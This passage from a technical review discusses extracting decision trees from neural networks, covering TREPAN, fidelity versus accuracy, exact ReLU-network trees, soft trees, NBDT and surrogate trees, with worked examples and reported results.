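
Sorting cannot help when the list of rules is enormous. If a unit has 20 inputs with equal weights and needs at least ten of them to be true, there are 184,756 combinations of ten, and each is a separate rule. TREPAN could express them all with one 10-of-20 test.

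## What an extracted tree shows, and why images are hard for it

The main evidence that an extracted tree explains a network is its fidelity, but a high score can mean little when the network gives one answer far more often than the other. Suppose a network answers "no" to 950 of 1,000 test cases. A tree with a single leaf that always answers "no" matches the network on 95% of cases. A larger tree that matches all the "no" answers but only 20 of the 50 "yes" answers has a fidelity of 97%, although it fails on most of the cases a reader probably cares about. Measuring fidelity separately for each answer reveals this failure, because the larger tree scores 100% on the "no" answers and 40% on the "yes" answers.

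### Agreement that does not come from the network

A tree may also agree with a network only because both have learned the same task. Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, trained networks with nine hidden units on four tabular datasets and compared each network with two trees. One tree learned from the true labels alone. The other learned from the network's predictions, using a simplified version of TREPAN that does not generate new inputs.

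| Prediction task | Agreement, tree trained on true labels | Agreement, tree trained on network's answers | Agreement of the second tree on the network's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 94.1% | 94.9% | 85.5% |
| Use of contraception | 82.0% | 93.6% | 90.4% |
| Nursery admission | 98.4% | 98.4% | 87.5% |
| Acceptability of a car | 93.1% | 95.1% | 38.5% |

On the income and nursery data, the tree built without the network agreed with it about as often as the tree built to imitate it. A fidelity of 95% or 98% on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that the imitating tree captured anything specific to the network.

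The network's mistakes are a better test, because a tree can't match them just by giving correct answers. The tree and the network agreed less often on these mistakes in all four datasets. The figure for cars is consistent with agreement on 5 of only 13 mistakes, so it is imprecise. Still, the tree and the network had almost the same accuracy on cars (96.0% and 96.2%) but mostly got different cars wrong.

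A tree and a network can agree on every example and still use different features. For example, hospital records might show that every patient with an abnormal exercise test takes a certain drug, and nobody else does. If the network relied on the test and the tree split on the drug, they would agree on every patient in the records but disagree about a new patient with an abnormal test who doesn't take the drug. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes the Rashomon effect, the general phenomenon of models with nearly identical performance relying on different features. The survey presents it as an opportunity because a developer can choose the most transparent of several equally accurate models, but it is a problem for someone trying to explain a particular network.

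TREPAN partly solves this problem. It samples each feature separately, so some of its artificial patients would have an abnormal test and no drug, and the network's predictions for them would show which feature matters. Sampling this way also produces unrealistic combinations, such as pregnant men. A method that generates only realistic patients would avoid these, but it may be unable to tell the two features apart.

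### Matching the network or predicting the truth

Whenever a network is wrong, a tree can match its answer or give the correct one, but not both. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and argued that researchers should judge the result by its accuracy if they are using the network to build an accurate, readable model, and by its fidelity if they want to understand the network. For the second goal, a tree that corrects the network's mistakes is a worse explanation.

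The two goals are easy to confuse, because a close imitation of a good network seems likely to predict well too. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested this with surrogates, simple models that stand in for complex ones. The surrogates were weighted sums of the features, not trees, and the networks predicted numbers. Eshbaugh measured fidelity with a linearity score,

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

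where f is the network, g is the linear surrogate that fits it best, E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. The score is 1 if the surrogate reproduces the network exactly, and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the network's average output.

For medical insurance costs, λ was 0.92, meaning that the surrogate missed 8% of the variation in the network's predictions. On the equivalent scale for predicting the true costs, the network scored 0.87, a linear model trained directly on the data scored 0.78, and the surrogate scored 0.67. The surrogate had therefore lost the network's advantage over a simple model.

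If the surrogate and the plain linear model are both least-squares fits and all the scores come from the same cases, the surrogate can do worse only if the network's errors follow a linear pattern. The gap of 0.11 between the two models would then account for most of the 0.13 that the network left unexplained. That suggests a systematic error that a simple correction could have removed, and a better-fitted network might not have produced such a gap.

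In Eshbaugh's experiment on Californian house prices, the network learned from the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 both there and in the top 10% of incomes. Its typical error was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle range but 0.086 lower in the top range, because the network had become much less accurate there. The fidelity score didn't reflect this change. These results don't make the surrogate a bad description of the network, but they show that high fidelity isn't evidence about house prices.

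### Unstable trees and small trees

A tree-building algorithm may produce a very different tree when the sample changes slightly. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, note that choosing splits one at a time can make trees unstable.

A small calculation shows how easily this happens. Suppose question A sorts 90 of 100 cases correctly and question B sorts 89, with A alone correct on six cases and B alone on five. An algorithm that counts correct cases puts A at the root. If we draw 100 cases at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, B sorts more cases correctly than A about a third of the time. The algorithm then puts B at the root and builds every branch below it from a different group of cases.

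Labelling more inputs with the network helps. With 10,000 cases in the same proportions, B would lead in only about one sample in 800. This is a good reason for TREPAN to use large samples, although a larger sample can't settle a choice between two questions that really are equally good.

Another remedy is to search for the best tree instead of growing one greedily. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* reviews methods that search a huge set of discrete possibilities and can prove that none is better than the one they return. If the best possible tree with eight leaves matches a network on only 85% of a sample, the cause is the size limit, not a poor search. Many of these problems are NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly, but better algorithms and hardware have made general-purpose solvers between a thousand and a million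 times faster since the early 2000s. An optimal tree is optimal only for its sample, and several different trees may be equally good.

Even a small tree can be hard to understand. TREPAN once produced a tree with two nodes, one of which tested whether at least 14 of 28 conditions held. The same survey treats simplicity only as a practical proxy for transparency.

Even a simple tree may not directly answer a reader's question. In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) give the example of a tree that classifies a cup of water as liquid if the room temperature plus the warming from a heater is between 0 and 100 degrees. Someone whose room is at −10 degrees wants to know how much warming the heater must add, and has to work out from the tree that the answer is between 10 and 110 degrees. Their program, REASONX, works out such answers by turning each path through a tree into a set of linear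 constraints. If the tree is a surrogate, the answers apply to the original model only as far as the tree is faithful to it, as State and colleagues acknowledge.

### Exact trees and their size

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) showed how to construct a tree that gives the network's answer for every possible input. Such a tree would remove the doubts about fidelity.

The idea is that once we know which ReLUs are on (those with a positive sum), the rest of the network is a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose a network answers "yes" if

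ReLU(x₁ − 2) + ReLU(x₂ − 3) − 4 > 0

The exact tree first asks whether x₁ is above 2 and then whether x₂ is above 3. That leaves four cases:

- If both are, the answer is "yes" when x₁ + x₂ is above 9.
- If only x₁ is, the answer is "yes" when x₁ is above 6.
- If only x₂ is, the answer is "yes" when x₂ is above 7.
- If neither is, the answer is always "no".

In a deeper network, the questions about the second layer depend on which first-layer units are on, so they differ between branches. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proves that such a tree exists for every feedforward ReLU network, and *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) presents an algorithm for networks that control machines or other systems. For a smooth activation function such as the sigmoid, Aytekin's construction needs infinitely many branches.

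Aytekin's best example is a network with four hidden units that had learned to approximate y = x². It used a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative sums instead of setting them to zero. The full tree had 16 leaves, but many were impossible to reach. For instance, if x is below −1.16, it must also be below 0.32, so a branch that requires otherwise can be removed. Removing the impossible branches left five leaves, each with a straight-line formula, and together these explain the network's output exactly. Aytekin points out that the boundaries between the leaves are not symmetrical about zero, so the network had not learned that x and −x have the same square. The network's output at x = 0.11 is also about −0.23, although no square is negative.

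Tree extraction doesn't scale well, however. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* (2020) gives this as the upper limit on the number of linear pieces. Aytekin notes that a first layer with 64 filters would need at least 2⁶⁴ branches, about 18 billion billion, before pruning.

How many of these combinations can occur depends on the number of inputs. With two inputs, ten first-layer units correspond to ten lines in a plane, which divide it into at most 56 regions, so at least 968 of the 1,024 combinations are impossible. With ten or more inputs, all 1,024 can occur. Images have so many inputs that excluding impossible combinations helps little. The first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's redesigned network applied 96 filters at 110 by 110 positions, so it had more than a million ReLUs.

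Exact rules can be unmanageable even for small tables. Lal and Mithal's main algorithm extracts rules that always match the network. For a network with nine hidden units trained on the income data, which has nine features, it produced 12,802 rules for the "yes" answer. The training data had only 1,793 distinct "yes" cases. The algorithm considers the features in a fixed order, which can break one rule into several, so a shorter exact list probably exists.

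They also kept only the rules that applied to at least one training case. That left 553 rules, which agreed with the network on 99.2% of test cases and 98.2% of its mistakes. But doing the same for cars and nursery admissions lowered agreement on mistakes to 53.8% and 53.1%, so the discarded rules were evidently important for explaining errors.

Extracted trees grow large because networks reuse their parts. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) works in the opposite direction and shows that M units are enough to represent an oblique tree with 2^M leaves. Ten units can represent 1,024 leaves because every branch shares the same weights, which a tree written out in full has to repeat.

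### Why pixels make poor questions

The brightness of one pixel reveals almost nothing about a photograph, because a dark pixel could belong to a black cat, a shadow or a tyre. In a table of patients, by contrast, each column holds the same measurement for every patient.

A tree that tests single pixels has even more difficulty when an object can move. Suppose a network takes a row of ten pixels, each 0 or 1, and outputs "yes" if two neighbouring pixels are both 1. A convolutional network needs only one filter, (1, 1), with a bias of −1. It applies the filter along the row and outputs "yes" if the largest result is above zero. The tree has to check all nine pairs. If the bright pair moves from pixels 1 and 2 to pixels 6 and 7, the tree's tests on all four pixels give different results, although the pattern is the same. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a horizontal pair has 49,952 possible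 positions.

Sampling is also harder with images. If TREPAN sampled each pixel separately, as it does with the columns of a table, its artificial images would look like static. The network would still label them, but those labels would be little help in understanding how it behaves on photographs.

Li and colleagues conclude that ordinary trees need tabular data or hand-made features and lack the capacity to approximate deep networks. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) write in *NBDT* that the modern successors to methods such as TREPAN and the prototypes of Krishnan and colleagues do poorly on standard image classification tasks and have been tried mainly on small tabular datasets and handwritten digits. Researchers who wanted trees for images therefore stopped using trees that test single pixels.

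### Soft trees trained on a network's answers

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, built trees whose questions use all the pixels at once.

Each node i of their tree has a filter w_i as large as the image and a bias b_i, and sends image x to the right with probability

p_i(x) = sigmoid(w_i · x + b_i)

An image therefore reaches every leaf with some probability. In a tree two levels deep, an image that goes right with probability 0.9 at the root and 0.8 at the next node reaches the rightmost leaf with probability 0.72. Each leaf holds a set of class probabilities that is the same for every image, and the tree's answer comes from the leaf the image is most likely to reach. The researchers fixed the size of the tree in advance and trained all the filters together by gradient descent, with a penalty that discouraged nodes from sending nearly all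 images down the same branch.

On handwritten digits, a tree of depth 8 trained on the true labels reached 94.45% accuracy. Training it on a mixture of the true labels and a convolutional network's predictions raised this to 96.76%. The network itself reached 99.21%, so the tree still made about four times as many mistakes.

Some filters were easy to interpret. One node near the bottom of a smaller tree separated 3s from 8s by whether there was ink in the two places where the ends of a 3 would join to make an 8. In a tree for Connect Four, the first node separated games with pieces at the edges of the board from those with pieces in the centre.

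Frosst and Hinton did not report how often the tree agreed with the digit network (its fidelity), but the two models' accuracies imply agreement on between 96.0% and 97.6% of test images. Even with agreement this high, the tree could have disagreed with the network on every image the network got wrong, since those were only 0.79% of the test set.

This matters less than it would for TREPAN, because Frosst and Hinton wanted to replace the network. They wrote that their tree "works in a completely different way", and proposed using it to make the decisions. In Zhou's terms, they were using a network to build a readable model. The tree is less accurate than the network, and its readability is limited. An explanation for one digit can involve eight filters of 784 weights each, and the filters are fixed in place, so shifting the digit still changes the result of every question.

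### Trees over a network's filters

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, replaced pixels with parts of objects. They built a separate tree for each category, such as birds, as follows:

1. Modify the top of a convolutional network and train it with an extra loss that encourages each filter to respond to only one part, such as a head.
2. For each image of the category, multiply each filter's activation by the gradient of the class score with respect to it. This estimates how much the filter contributed to the score.
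3. Start with one leaf per image, and repeatedly merge groups in which the network uses the filters in similar ways. Nodes near the root describe many images, and nodes further down describe fewer.
4. Label each filter by hand with the part it responds to.

A node can then show, for example, that a head filter contributed 2.32% of the score and a feet filter 0.72%. *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (2018) points out that the tree is not designed for classification. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless measured how well it classified images, along with how closely its nodes matched the contributions calculated for each image. A match of 1 is perfect. For a modified VGG-16 network on six kinds of animal, the averages were:

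| Level of the tree | Nodes at that level | Match with the network's contributions | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 3.8 | 0.22 | 94.2% |
| 10th | 59.0 | 0.36 | 90.1% |
| 100th | 361.5 | 0.67 | 89.4% |
| Leaves | One per image | 1.00 | 88.2% |

The network's own accuracy was 95.4%, so the tree and the network must have agreed on at least 89.6% of images at the second level. Yet the match between their contributions was only 0.22. This is direct evidence that a model can reproduce most of a network's answers while poorly representing how the network reached them.

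The match improves further down, but only as the tree becomes too large to read. The match is perfect at the leaves only because each leaf stores the contributions for its own image. Zhang and colleagues call the tree an approximate explanation. It also describes a modified network instead of the original and covers only the layers above the chosen filters, and the method does not work with the skip connections in residual networks such as ResNet-50.

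### A tree in place of the last layer

Wan and colleagues turned only the last layer of a network into a tree. The last layer of an ordinary network has one list of weights for each class. They grouped classes with similar weights into pairs, then grouped the pairs, and so on up to a single root. They gave each internal node the average of the weights below it. At each node, the tree compares the image's final hidden activations with the weights of the two children and turns the results into probabilities.

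The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path. Suppose the root gives "vehicle" 0.55 and "animal" 0.45. If "car" and "truck" each get 0.5 within "vehicle", each has a final probability of 0.275. If "cat" gets 0.95 within "animal", its final probability is about 0.43, the highest of the three. Later branches can thus correct an uncertain choice at the root, but in this example a reader who follows the more probable branch at each step will reach the wrong class.

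This approach preserved accuracy far better than the others. On ImageNet, the tree version of an EfficientNet scored 76.60%, compared with 77.23% for the original. On CIFAR-100, a tree built from a ResNet-18 scored 77.09%, slightly above the original's 75.92%. A classic decision tree grown by information gain on the same network's features reached only 64.45%.

These good results required retraining the network with an additional loss that rewards correct decisions at the internal nodes. Without that loss, the CIFAR-100 tree scored 61.93%, so it must have disagreed with the original network on at least 14% of images. The accurate tree therefore describes the retrained network and would be a poor guide to the original.

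Wan and colleagues also tested whether people could use the explanations. Participants saw three images, one of which the model had misclassified, and had to find the mistake. They succeeded in 237 of 600 responses when shown the tree's sequence of decisions, and in 87 of 600 when shown saliency maps and class probabilities. Random guessing would succeed about 200 times, so the tree was only modestly better than guessing, and the saliency maps seem to have misled people. The design may have lowered the tree's score, since participants did not see its final decision, where about 37% of its errors occurred.

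In another test, people classified very blurred images with help from two models that disagreed. One model showed its tree decisions and the other showed a saliency map, and each was right in 30% of the examples. People agreed with the tree in 52% of responses and with the other model in 28%. Wan and colleagues count this as an improvement in trust, but it is also a warning, because people agreed with the tree much more often than it was right.

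The tests at the tree's nodes remain hard to interpret. A node labelled "animal" tests a weighted sum of hidden activations, and its label comes from WordNet, a hierarchy of nouns, not from the network. The tree shows the order in which the model narrows down the classes, but not how the network turns pixels into those activations. *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, by Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, also leaves the network's features unexplained. Its model feeds the output of convolutional layers into an oblique tree and shortens the tests by limiting each to a few features.

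### Surrogate trees in 2026

Researchers still use surrogate trees, mainly for tabular data, but many of these trees are no longer meant to imitate a whole model. LIME, a widely used method for explaining single predictions, fits a simple surrogate to altered copies of the input and gives the closest copies the most weight. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use a decision tree to set up a small neural network with the same splits, then soften the splits and adjust them by gradient descent. They report consistently higher fidelity than LIME's usual surrogates on several standard tabular datasets. They also measure stability by repeating the explanation with new random copies and comparing the resulting lists of important features. A surrogate that is accurate near one patient may be useless for another, so these surrogates don't provide the overview that TREPAN was meant to give.

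Another option is to train a good tree directly. Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026) write an oblique tree as a neural network with exactly the same behaviour, which lets them train it by gradient descent without softening its decisions. The trained network converts back into a tree with no loss of fidelity, because the tree doesn't have to imitate a separate network.

This may be the better choice for many tables, since Bouyahia and Kalogeratos note that tree-based models consistently outperformed neural networks on such data until recently. The best of these models often combine many trees and are themselves hard to read. State and colleagues list several algorithms that turn such a combination into a single tree, and in some cases one can find the smallest tree that gives the same answer for every input.
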